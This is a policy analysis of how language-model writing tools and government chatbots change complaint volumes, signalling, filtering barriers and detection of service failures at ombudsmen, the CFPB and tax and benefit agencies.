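The American evidence suggests that language models do not mainly help people who already complained well, so they may not deepen the inequalities found in New York's tree reports. According to Shin and colleagues, people in areas where many residents speak another language at home took up the tools first, and other areas caught up by 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated the share of model-assisted writing in complaints at 19.9% in areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. However, they found less use outside the most urban areas (10.9%) than within them (18.2%).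 These are averages for places, so they cannot show that the individuals using the models had poor English or little education.

Lack of legal knowledge is another barrier. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which presents a chatbot for Indian consumers, notes that people can complain without a lawyer but still have to deal with legal language, strict time limits and rules about which body has jurisdiction. The chatbot looks up current information in a small knowledge base before it answers, which should make it less likely to invent a rule.

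Armstrong and colleagues tested the effect of help with language. They asked 400 people, half of them native English speakers, to complain about a climbing rope whose small print said it was unsuitable for climbing. Half of each group could press a button to see an improved version of their complaint beside the original. Second-language speakers with the tool rated their confidence in their ability to complain at an average of 5.73 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for those without it, and their chance of success at 5.28, compared with 4.60. The tool made no significant difference to native speakers' ratings, although in a separate test 81% of native speakers had said they would like such a tool, as had 91% of second-language speakers.

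The team also showed complaints about a hotel to 95 professional complaint handlers. The handlers found the AI-assisted version clearer and thought it more likely to get a timely response. They did not consider it significantly more legitimate or feel significantly more able to resolve it.

These results make it plausible that such a tool would prompt complaints from people who now stay silent, but they do not demonstrate it. The researchers asked every participant to complain about an imaginary purchase. The second-language speakers lived in non-English-speaking countries, so they were not the migrants an Australian ombudsman most needs to reach.

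### When effort stops being evidence

Before language models, officials could learn something about a person from the effort that person put into writing a complaint. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is informative because people in a different position would not find it worthwhile. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence modelled how a qualification can show employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful in earning it, because less able workers would find it too hard to obtain.

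The same reasoning applies to complaints. Someone who weighs up costs and benefits will complain if

chance of a remedy × value of the remedy > cost of complaining.

Suppose 500 people have a problem with a council service, and each has a 50% chance of a remedy if they complain. A remedy would be worth £200 to the 100 people whose problem is serious and £20 to the other 400. Writing a complaint takes time and effort worth £30 to most people. But 40 of the people with serious problems have poor English, and for them the time and effort is worth £120.

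People with minor problems stay silent, because half of £20 is less than £30. The 40 people with serious problems and poor English also stay silent, because half of £200 is less than £120. The council receives 60 complaints, all of them serious. In the terms used earlier for filters, the friction has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%.

A language model now reduces the cost of complaining to £5 for everybody, and all 500 people complain. The lower cost raises recall to 100%, because the council hears from the 40 people it used to miss, but it also reduces precision to 20%. The extra volume creates difficulties of its own, and the council can no longer assume that a problem is serious because somebody took the trouble to write.

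The example makes friction look more useful than it was. People also complain out of anger or principle, and how hard it was to write a complaint always depended on education as well as on how much someone cared. A confident writer with a trivial grievance could easily make a stronger case than a desperate person who wrote badly.

Hiring offers only an analogy. Employers can treat a carefully tailored application as a sign of interest because tailoring takes time, but this stops working when a model can tailor a hundred applications in an afternoon. Employers use models to write too. Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2023 models accounted for up to about 10% of the text in small firms' job advertisements, and 10–15% for some roles at small firms founded after 2015. They warn that applicants may find it harder to tell good employers from bad ones.

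The analogy with hiring is limited because employers and complaints offices need to know different things. An employer wants to judge ability, which is hard to observe directly, but a council can look up whether a child received therapy. Complaints offices can therefore replace the lost signal with evidence they can check, such as dates, account numbers and photographs, provided the model leaves it in.

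Some readers may instead start to distrust anything that looks machine-written. Shin and colleagues cite research on "AI user aversion", the tendency to take a sender's concerns less seriously because the sender used AI. They argue that companies that dismissed AI-written complaints would most harm vulnerable customers, since people who use models tend to be those who would do worse without them.

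### Urgency and emotion

Officials also judge severity by tone, which models can change too. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2026) surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants in China. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 20 citizens' messages and the official replies, all taken from a national message board. The citizens rated the replies and preferred the rewritten ones. Each civil servant rated six of the citizens' messages, three of them rewritten, without knowing that AI had altered any.

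On a five-point scale, rewriting raised the messages' politeness by 0.52 points, their clarity by 0.15 and the ease of replying by 0.13. Perceived urgency fell by 0.07 and the empathy that officials thought a reply needed fell by 0.11, but neither change was statistically significant. For complaints alone, the empathy rating fell from 3.50 to 3.24. That result deserves some caution, because in its tests for individual message types the study reports even a change from 3.89 to 3.91 as highly significant.

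Zhang and Nie conclude that worries about AI flattening emotion may be overstated. Their finding on urgency is reassuring, especially because their prompt told the model to soften emotional and accusatory language. Officials seem to have judged urgency largely by what had happened.

However, the study reports averages, and an official deciding which complaint to read first needs to see differences between messages. If rewriting lowered a desperate message from 5 to 4 and raised a routine one from 2 to 3, the average would stay at 3.5 while the gap shrank from three points to one. The survey used 20 original messages, only four of them complaints, which is too few to establish how often this happens. The prompt also included an instruction to retain all essential details, which people who write their own prompts may not think to include.

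### Asking for people's own words

Several ombudsmen now ask the public to describe problems in their own words. The Irish Office of the Ombudsman accepts that AI can help with grammar and organising thoughts. But it says the most useful information is a simple description of what happened and answers to the specific questions on its web form. It also says that cases with long AI-generated documents generally take longer, and reminds people that they are responsible for the accuracy of what they send.

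This advice protects the personal detail that both redress and detection depend on. It is hardest on people who have trouble finding the words, who also seem to gain most from a model's help. Specific questions reduce the difficulty, since answering "When did the sessions stop?" is easier than writing a letter.

Ombudsman Western Australia tries to meet both needs. It tells agencies that the use of AI does not matter as long as they can understand the problem, and that if they can't, they should phone or write to the person for an explanation. Its own form begins "Tell us what happened in your own words". For people who still want to use a chatbot, the Ombudsman suggests that agencies provide a short prompt asking for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice, with spaces for what happened and what they want done.

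Agencies that offer their own writing tool could also collect both the citizen's original text and the model's version. Participants in the New South Wales test could see the two side by side. Staff could work from the clearer version and search the original for details that the model had dropped.

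## Surges in volume and the barriers agencies raise

Once a complaint takes minutes to write, people may send more complaints, longer ones, or both. Public bodies in many countries say this is happening, and some have responded by making it harder to complain.

### Eighty-four services under strain

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for such surges in 12 countries. They call a surge "agentic flooding" if AI tools cause it and it puts a service under substantial strain. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 candidate services in 13 areas of government. They included a service only if AI could plausibly make it easier to use, demand had changed, and an official or another credible source attributed the change to AI. After further searches and human checks, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions qualified.

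Officials themselves named AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, a language model produced a legally competent text and a person submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues did not yet see software navigating government websites on its own. Ten cases concerned regulatory complaints and reporting, the largest group after courts and legal services.

Schmitz and colleagues state that their data cannot support a causal claim about AI or an estimate of how common these surges are. Only 25 cases include figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume began to rise before ChatGPT's release. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news and talk to one another, and an agency may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own service. The search could also have missed many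 real surges, because it included a service only if somebody had publicly blamed AI.

The study distinguishes quantitative flooding, in which a service receives more requests, from qualitative flooding, in which each request becomes longer or more complicated. It records more requests in 50 cases and more complex requests in 76, with both in 42. Complexity may be recorded more often partly because it is easier to notice. Staff can recognise a machine-written letter, but they can't tell whether a person or a machine filled in a short web form.

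An office that receives 100 two-page complaints has 200 pages to read. Another 100 complaints of that length would double the reading and may reveal 100 more problems, but if the original complaints were ten times as long, the office would have 2,000 pages to read and may learn nothing new. 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article, reports that an organisation of British local government lawyers says most complaints have become about ten times as long. In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, the local reporter Nicholas Thomas (2026) describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted correspondence at Newport council in Wales that risks obscuring important issues.

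A complaint can also create more work after it arrives. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told a regulator's review that heavy use of AI had made some parties more entrenched, which affected how many cases went to a final decision. Those cases take up an ombudsman's time as well as an investigator's.

### Rising complaints in Britain

Complaints to ombudsmen have risen steeply across Britain. In England, complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose 16% in 2024-25 and 33% in 2025-26. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman received 5,021 complaints in 2024-25 and 6,588 a year later, a rise of 31%, according to its *Statistics 2024-25* and *Statistics 2025-26*. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports that complaints rose 42% for health boards, 27% for local authorities and 25% for housing associations. The Parliamentary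 and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about government departments and the health service in England, also saw record demand, according to its *Annual report 2025 to 2026*.

The journalist Martin Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. In *Generative complaints*, he finds a broad upward trend and thinks it would be surprising if AI played no part, since chatbots explain where to complain and offer to draft the complaint. But he calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal", and none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role. Some jumps have nothing to do with AI. Complaints to the Pensions Ombudsman rose sharply in 2023 because people rushed to use its online form when it returned to service.

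There is good evidence that easier reporting increases volume even without AI. Research cited by Schmitz and colleagues found that an app for requesting municipal services in Boston led to 33% more reports. But the English figures could also reflect real failures. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%, housing by 46% and children's services by 41%, while those about adult care rose by 23%, according to Local Government Lawyer. These differences suggest that something changed in particular services, but they also fit an AI explanation, because Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk where people stand to gain money and the process used to be difficult.

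An independent count of failures would help show whether complaints rose because councils failed more often or because people became more likely to complain. If the number of education plans issued late stayed flat while complaints about them rose by 41%, a larger share of the affected families must have complained. If late plans also rose by 41%, the additional delays would explain the increase without any effect from chatbots.

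### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Of the complaints systems discussed here, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has had the largest surge. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, concerned credit or consumer reporting. Most of these are disputes over the records that credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep about people's debts and payments. Complaints in this category have grown by 3,654% since 2019 according to the annual report, and by more than 3,700% according to a later CFPB statement.

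Language models cannot explain the start of this surge, because total complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The CFPB lists several other causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and people who complain repeatedly. The total also overstates the number of people complaining, because one submission can name up to four companies. A single error on a credit report can therefore produce complaints about all three big credit bureaus and the lender. Still, complaints about things other than credit reporting grew roughly fourfold, from about 198,000 in 2019 to 829,000 in 2025.

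On 4 February 2026 the CFPB put new warnings in front of its complaint form, telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) reports that people must also agree to statements about their eligibility, and that the warnings appear even if the complaint is about a mortgage. In June the CFPB added an identity check that requires both an email address and a mobile phone number from anyone creating an online account. It also planned to validate postal addresses and was considering a category that companies could use to return complaints from people who seemed to be abusing the process.

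The CFPB argues that abusive complaints delay legitimate ones and make its data an unreliable guide to the market. It also says that credit repair firms use its form to get round the dispute procedure in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8% of those the CFPB sent them, because they suspected fraud. More than 90% of these returns came from one of the national credit bureaus. Fraudsters would have little reason to favour one bureau so heavily, so that bureau may have applied the fraud label more freely than the others. The CFPB found that companies used such categories differently.

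The evidence of delay is weaker. Of the complaints the CFPB forwarded to companies in 2025, it sent 97% within a day, and companies responded on time to 99.6%. Those figures don't show whether companies gave each complaint less attention, or whether CFPB staff had less time to look for patterns. Staff may soon have less time for another reason. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the consumer response team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025.

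Consumer groups reply that the volume reflects real errors, which can raise people's interest rates or deprive them of a job or a home. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse and no test for telling it from a legitimate concern. It also says that more than two million people got relief through credit reporting complaints in 2025. The CFPB's figure of 2.1 million counts complaints, so the number of people must be smaller, but it is still large for a system said to be full of fictitious claims.

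Relief doesn't settle the argument, however, because companies defined it differently and often granted it to complaints copied from templates too. Finding out how many of the entries that credit bureaus deleted were wrong would require checking a random sample of them against lenders' records.

The surge makes new faults harder to detect mainly in credit reporting, where a fault would now need about six times as many complaints as in 2019 to stand out. An analyst studying mortgages has only 30,416 complaints to search. Debt collection complaints also grew, but most other categories remain small enough to study separately. The February notices still apply to them, so the CFPB is also discouraging complaints in categories where volume is much less of a problem.

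The prior-dispute rule may also exclude fewer complaints than its prominence suggests. In 88% of credit reporting complaints that companies answered, consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. If all of them had made a formal dispute, the rule would exclude about one in eight of these complaints. Some will have only phoned, however, and the CFPB notes that companies report different rates from consumers. Requiring a dispute first has some logic, since the CFPB's annual report to Congress under the Act already concentrates on people who appear to have done so (CFPB, 2025). But if a credit bureau corrects 10,000 identical errors one at a time, the CFPB may not learn that they had a common cause.

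### What each barrier keeps out

Governments had responded to the surge in more than half of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They added barriers in 14 cases and introduced AI tools in 21. The study did not measure how well these responses worked or whom they turned away, so the design of each barrier is the best guide to its effects.

A fee keeps out people who don't think a remedy is worth the money. In the earlier example of a council with 500 affected residents, language models cut the cost of complaining to £5 and everybody complained, including 400 people for whom a remedy was worth only £20. If the council charges £25, complaining costs £30 again. With an even chance of a remedy, those 400 can each expect to gain only £10 and won't complain, while the 100 residents with serious problems can each expect to gain £100 and still will. The 100 include 40 people with poor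 English whom the effort of writing used to keep out, so in theory the fee is a better filter than that effort was.

This assumes that £25 matters equally to everyone. If 30 of the 100 can't afford it, the council won't hear from them, however strong their cases are. It also assumes that people judge their chances correctly, because a fee deters those who expect to lose, whether or not their claims are valid. Someone with a groundless claim for £1,000 will pay if a chatbot has persuaded them that they have an even chance of winning, and someone with a valid claim may not pay if they expect officials to ignore it.

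The £25 cost of complaining can also hide a fault that costs each person little. No single resident has a reason to spend that much reporting a minor problem, but the 400 minor problems are worth £8,000 in total, and the council would want to know if they have a common cause.

When people had to write their own complaints, the effort deterred those who write badly. Language models can now do the writing, so agencies that want to restore friction have to ask for things a model can't supply, such as money, a phone number or a visit in person. This shifts the burden from people who write badly towards people who are poor, disabled or far from an office. Many people are in both groups, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction disproportionately deters poorer and less digitally literate users.

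Identity checks remove complaints from invented people and from software that submits under thousands of names. They do little to stop real customers from pasting in a template, and a credit repair firm can ask its clients to pass on their verification codes. The checks may also exclude people who have no mobile phone or who are helping someone else complain. The CFPB says it is preparing guidance for adults acting for ageing parents and for the spouses of service members.

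A limit on complaints per person stops somebody from filing hundreds without affecting people who file one. It generally requires an identity check, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems. It doesn't reduce the volume when 100,000 people each file once, or the length of what they send. Agencies also need to set the limit to suit the subject, since one error on a credit report can justify four complaints, and a housing adviser may write on behalf of a whole building.

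German and Japanese authorities have dismissed responses to public consultations in batches. Repeated text matters less in a consultation, which is partly a search for arguments, because further copies of an argument add little. But each copy of a complaint may describe a separate incident. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), credit bureaus' software nonetheless rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which the CFPB acknowledged is hard to reconcile with consumers' use of ChatGPT. Two strangers with unrelated errors may send the same sentences because they used the same chatbot, while a firm that knows about the filter can have a model reword every copy. An agency would lose less information if it grouped similar complaints, answered them together and recorded how many it received.

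In a consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities also blocked submissions by internet address. This can stop a flood of submissions from a single computer, but it shuts out everyone else who uses the same connection, for example in a library or a hostel. A determined sender can switch to another address.

None of these barriers makes complaints shorter. To do that, some British bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Guardian's reporting. A word limit turns nobody away, but it may lead people to leave out the date or place that an analyst needs. A template that asks for those details reduces this risk.

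In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, the civic technology charity mySociety argues that agencies should choose openly how to ration their attention instead of putting barriers back without thinking about it. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office prioritises freedom of information complaints by public benefit, and the British Academy chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cut-off. Choosing complaints at random would deny some people a remedy through no fault of their own, but unlike a fee, it would leave analysts with a representative sample.

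### How many complaints ombudsmen uphold

Published figures show no clear fall in the share of complaints that ombudsmen uphold, although a fall would be expected if AI mainly encouraged weak complaints. The MJ's *Local government complaints increase* reports that England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 54% of its detailed investigations in 2016-17. In 2025-26 it upheld 3,707 of 4,335, or 86%. In Scotland the share fell from 86% of 176 investigations to 81% of 163, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

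These percentages depend heavily on which complaints an ombudsman chooses to investigate. The English ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints in 2025-26. It investigated only a fifth of them and upheld 17% of the total. If it receives thousands of weak complaints and rejects them at the first stage, the share it upholds after investigation need not change.

The Welsh ombudsman publishes a figure closer to that broader measure. Nation.Cymru reports that the ombudsman found a problem and intervened in 18% of the complaints about public services that it closed in 2024-25, down from 20% the year before. This small fall came before the increases reported for 2025-26.

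In England, the number of cases in which a council had already dealt with the complaint properly rose by 20% in 2025-26, which the ombudsman took as a sign that councils were improving. But total complaints rose by 33%, so these cases became a smaller share of all decisions unless decisions grew much more slowly than complaints.

The upheld share could fall clearly without complaints becoming less useful. Suppose an ombudsman upholds 200 of 1,000 complaints one year and 255 of 1,500 the next. The share drops from 20% to 17%, but the ombudsman has found 55 more cases in which something went wrong. The 500 extra complaints were weaker on average, with 11% upheld, but they were still worth having if the office had the capacity to read them.

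In practice an office may not be able to uphold more complaints, because it has a fixed number of investigators. The Scottish ombudsman received 1,567 more complaints in 2025-26 than the year before, yet completed 13 fewer investigations. The share of complaints upheld also depends on the mix of subjects. In 2024-25 England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman found fault in 91% of education and children's cases, according to its *Children’s complaints still dominate Ombudsman casework in 2024-25*. A surge in complaints about a service with a lower rate would reduce the overall share even if no complaint became weaker.

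Whether a complaint is upheld also does not show how much an agency can learn from it. A council that already knows it has too few therapists learns little from the thousandth valid complaint about the shortage, and a complaint that arrives too late for the ombudsman to investigate may be the first account of a new fault.

To find out whether the quality of complaints has changed, an ombudsman could investigate a random sample each year, including complaints it would normally turn away. With 400 complaints in each year's sample, a fall in the share with merit from 20% to 12% would be too large to attribute to chance.

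## Chatbots that answer before a complaint is recorded

Chatbots reach people who have a problem but may not yet know whether they want to complain about it, whereas fees and identity checks deter people who have already decided to complain. Many people only need information, so answering them before recording a complaint can save them and the agency time. But some people who meant to complain also leave after getting an answer, and agencies rarely know how many.

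### From a message to a record

Suppose Mrs E, the mother in Buckinghamshire, had begun by asking a council chatbot, "Why has my son had only four speech therapy sessions?" She would also have been reporting that the council had broken a legal duty. A chatbot designed to answer questions would search the council's web pages for relevant passages and have a language model write a reply from them. The reply might explain accurately how education plans work and suggest that she speak to the school, and she might not then look for the complaint form.

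A contact like hers can end at any of these steps without a complaint on record.

| Step | How the contact can end | What the agency may keep |
|---|---|---|
| The person describes the problem | The system can't interpret the message, and the person leaves | A contact with no subject |
| The system treats it as a question or a complaint | It takes a complaint for a question and never mentions the complaints procedure | A topic, such as "speech therapy" |
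| The system answers | The person believes the answer, right or wrong, or gives up | A chat marked as answered |
| The system offers a form or a member of staff | The person can't sign in, leaves the form unfinished or abandons the queue | A click or an abandoned call |
| The system closes the conversation | The chat times out before the person submits anything | A transcript, until the agency deletes it |

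The "share not deflected" in the earlier formula is the product of the shares of people who continue past each of these five steps. If a fifth of the remaining people with a genuine complaint dropped out at each step, only about a third would have their complaint recorded (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though no single step would look alarming.

Large services lose people at several of these steps. The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that 3.8 million callers hung up inside the automated phone menu between May and September 2025 without giving a response or completing a task. The agency also cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day, instead of moving it to the next day.

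Canada's tax agency, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), uses a chatbot as the first step towards a live chat with staff. The live chat is available only inside a person's online account, according to the agency's *CRA's online chat services*. People who can't sign in have to phone instead, and many do. In a sample of recorded calls about individual taxes and benefits, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that 45% of the questions about callers' own accounts concerned trouble with the online portal.

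### What containment and deflection rates count

A common measure of an automated service is its containment rate:

containment rate = contacts that end without reaching staff ÷ contacts that start with the automated system.

The deflection rate measures whether anyone recorded a complaint:

deflection rate = contacts that end without a recorded complaint ÷ all contacts.

Containment and deflection can occur separately. Tang's call to 311 was not contained, because it reached a helpful human, but it was deflected, because it produced no case number. A chatbot that files a complaint by itself contains the contact without deflecting it.

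Neither rate measures whether the person's problem was solved. Suppose two councils each receive 1,000 chats, and 700 of them end without reaching staff. In the first council, 600 of those 700 people got what they needed and the rest gave up, while in the second only 300 got what they needed. Both councils report a containment rate of 70%. If the second council made the link to its staff harder to find, its rate would probably rise, and a manager might take that for an improvement.

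Some people also leave satisfied with a wrong answer. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for a benefit may thank the chatbot and never claim money they are legally entitled to. A survey straight after the chat would count the conversation as a success.

The US Social Security Administration's national phone line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million and employees handled 33 million. Callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million met a busy signal. The agency counts calls handled by automation and by employees together as callers "served", a total that rose 65% in a year. Calls handled by automation grew from about 300,000 a month to 2.9 million, helped by a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says callers with more complicated problems can try to get past the chatbot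 by saying "agent".

The agency counts a caller as served even if they choose an option, hear something irrelevant and hang up. Until April 2025 it counted each automated response instead of each call, so one person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location counted twice. Of the callers who answered its survey question, 87% said the first contact had resolved their issue, but the agency offers that survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. It collects comments about automation on its website, which someone who has just given up on the phone has little reason to visit.

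The Canada Revenue Agency uses "deflected" more narrowly, for calls it sends to automated services with no option to speak to an agent. It deflected 1.4 million calls in 2023–24 and 8.6 million in 2024–25, then more than 4 million in April 2025 alone, the month when most tax returns are due. Most of these callers probably had ordinary tax questions rather than complaints. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but the auditors found that it had surveyed callers from under 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to reach an agent.

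No study has measured how many people came to any of these services with a complaint and left without making one, and complaint totals can't be used to work out the number. Complaints about service at the Canadian agency's contact centres rose by 145% between 2021–22 and 2024–25, but the agency reintroduced deflection only in the autumn of 2024. The Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson's *Annual Report 2025–2026* records the highest number of complaints to that office since the pandemic. The people who made them had either got past the automated services or never encountered them, so the total is of little help in estimating how many others gave up.

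### Chatbots that help people complain

Two Indian systems are built on the assumption that the user has a grievance. One is Samadhan Didi, a chatbot that the national government added to its grievance portal, CPGRAMS, on 30 May 2026. Previously, people had to work out which ministry, department, category and sub-category their problem belonged to. The newspaper Daily Excelsior reports that they can now explain the problem aloud in plain words, and the chatbot asks a few clarifying questions, chooses the category and files the grievance. ANI's *CPGRAMS Crosses 15.2 Lakh Grievances* (2026) reports that the chatbot works in all 22 of India's official languages.

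This could bring in many people who would otherwise stay silent, especially the first-time users and people with limited digital skills whom CPGRAMS (2026) aims to reach. It also avoids the risk of answering a complaint as if it were a question. People can still drop out during the clarifying questions, and the published figures don't show how often they do. CPGRAMS (2026) reports 9,475 state-level grievances in July from its Common Service Centres, where local operators help people use government websites, but gives no figure for the chatbot.

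Other figures are consistent with the chatbot making it easier to complain. New registrations on the portal rose from 65,174 in May to 107,186 in July, and grievances about state governments rose from 85,900 to 101,047. But grievances had already been rising for most of the year, and the July figures would be the same if the extra people had used the website instead.

The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh publishes a count of grievances registered through its chatbot. The total had reached 23,100 by 11 September, according to IANS's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026). To judge how well the chatbot works, we would also need to know how many people tried to register a grievance. If 25,000 people tried, 92% succeeded, but if 100,000 tried, more than three quarters left without a record. The state would then have to find out whether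 those people had lost patience, lost their connection or found that they didn't need to complain.

### The English ombudsman's assistant

The ombudsman who investigated Mrs E's complaint now has a chatbot too. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant*, its January 2026 launch announcement, explains that the chatbot helps people understand how to complain and what the ombudsman can look at. It doesn't take or decide complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *LGSCO Chatbot*, a later entry in the British government's register of such tools, adds that the chatbot uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and is instructed to answer only from the ombudsman's own website and documents. If these contain no answer, it should say it doesn't know.

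People hold between 1,000 and 2,000 conversations a month with the ombudsman's chatbot, which is a lot for an office that received about 2,300 complaints a month in 2025-26. Anyone can still complain whatever the chatbot tells them, and a member of staff will review the complaint. The ombudsman has also kept its phone, postal and online routes open, so the chatbot is a much weaker barrier than a phone line with no option to reach a person.

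As measures of success, the ombudsman hopes to see fewer calls to staff, fewer referrals to other organisations and fewer "premature" complaints, which people make before their council has had a proper chance to respond. Good advice about when to complain is useful, because someone who complains too early usually gets nothing except a delay. But premature complaints would also fall if people gave up after being told to go back to the council. The ombudsman could tell the difference only by finding out how many of these people then complained to the council, and how many later returned to the ombudsman.

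Premature complaints can also help the ombudsman detect failing services. Each concerns a particular council and service, and fifty about the same council in one month might be the first sign of a collapse like the one in Buckinghamshire. If the chatbot sends all fifty people back to the council, the ombudsman will have to look for that sign in the chats.

### When an answer is better than a complaint

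Government phone lines can be slow and inaccurate, though people who worry about chatbots sometimes compare them with a patient official who answers at once. In 2024–25, callers to the Canada Revenue Agency waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent, and only 18% got through within 15 minutes. When auditors called with general questions about individual taxes, agents answered correctly 17% of the time.

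The agency's chatbot at the time, Charlie, answered two of the auditors' six questions correctly. The auditor general called this "a little more accurate than reaching an agent", according to the radio station CJME. Six questions are too few to support that comparison, since a chatbot with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78% could plausibly have got two right. The journalist Escoto notes that Charlie was a rule-based system. Other publicly available AI tools answered five of the six questions correctly.

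In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before its release. Canada.ca (2025) reports higher accuracy for AI Answers, a separate Canadian government service, at 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials. The trials covered 7,851 questions in total, and experts evaluated 30% of them. AI Answers ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed, so accuracy is likely to improve further.

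A quick answer from a chatbot is better for most people than half an hour on hold, and it can shorten the queue for people who need to reach staff with real complaints. Average hold times at the Social Security Administration fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September, but the agency counts people who accept a callback as having waited no time, and it also moved about 1,000 office staff to the phones. Answering routine questions early can also make a new fault easier to spot.

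The Canada Revenue Agency announced in *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) that its new chatbot had allowed users "to find their own answers" to more than 657,000 questions between late February and the end of April. Even if the chatbot was right 90% of the time, about 66,000 of those answers were wrong. The agency did not publish how many people acted on an answer, called afterwards or had to correct a tax return.

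### A wrong letter

A chatbot that passes accuracy tests can also hide a fault, because these tests usually check an answer against the rules and not against the person's case. Suppose a software error causes a benefits office to send 20,000 people a letter demanding £80 that they don't owe. That week, 4,000 of them ask the office's chatbot about it. The chatbot replies that people who have received too much money must repay it, and explains how to pay in instalments. A tester would mark this reply as accurate because it states the rules correctly, but it doesn't help any of the 4,000 people who asked.

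After reading the reply, 3,000 people leave, and some of them pay. The other 1,000 say the letter is wrong, and the chatbot gives them a link to the complaint form. Of these, 200 open the form and 40 finish it. The office's deflection rate for these chats is 3,960 out of 4,000, or 99%, which may be its highest weekly rate so far.

The 40 complaints join a category that normally receives 400 a week, so they have only an 18% chance of setting off the alarm that week, as the earlier table shows. The 4,000 extra chats would be much easier to detect. If the office usually has 2,500 chats a week about repayments, the standard deviation is about 50, and the increase is 80 times that. Even if the standard deviation were ten times larger, the increase would still be eight standard deviations.

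However, a correct batch of letters would also prompt questions, so a busy week doesn't necessarily mean the letters were wrong. The office could compare the number of chats with the number after earlier mailings. If 5% of recipients usually contact the chatbot, the office should expect 1,000 chats from 20,000 letters, and 4,000 would need explaining.

A member of staff could also read 20 of that week's 6,500 chats, chosen at random. In at least 1,000 of the 6,500, a person disputes a letter, so the reader would expect to find about three disputes and would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Some people dispute correct letters, so three disputes would not prove that anything was wrong. They would give the office a reason to check three accounts, and it would find that all three were wrong.

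### What agencies would need to do with chat logs

Agencies could therefore learn more from chat logs than from complaint forms. The logs include messages from people who would never make a formal complaint, and they preserve both the person's own words and the agency's answers. To use them, the office in the example would have to keep the logs, label them by more than topic, search them for faults in its services and link them to later complaints.

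The English ombudsman deletes chats after a month, and only four members of staff can read them before then. This protects people who type in private details, but it limits what anyone can learn about problems that unfold over months. Mrs E went to the ombudsman five months after she first complained to the council. If she had asked the ombudsman's chatbot for advice when she first complained, that chat would have been deleted by the time she returned. The ombudsman also gathers data on the volume, subjects and main themes of the chats. It could safely keep a record of this kind much longer than the transcripts, but the record would need to include what had gone wrong.

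The Canada Revenue Agency already sorts the questions its chatbot receives by topic. Nardi reports that users asked more than 430,000 questions about "electronic services" between February and April 2025. That label groups people asking how to register with people locked out of the website. A second label showing whether the person reports a problem would separate them. A language model could add this label to every chat, although staff would have to check how many problems it missed.

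Agencies read some of their logs, mainly to improve their automated services. Social Security routinely reviews transcripts to find problems and update its answers. The English ombudsman's staff check every week for questions the chatbot couldn't answer and answers that could be improved. A review of unanswered questions would find nothing in the example of the wrong letter, because the chatbot answered all 4,000.

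Agencies can search chatbot transcripts without reading all of them. When members of parliament asked how the new Canadian chatbot was performing, the tax agency replied that it could not precisely determine the number of correct answers without reviewing all the transcripts. An exact count would require that, but experts could review 1,000 transcripts chosen at random and, if accuracy were about 90%, estimate it to within two percentage points. They could also note how many people were trying to report a fault.

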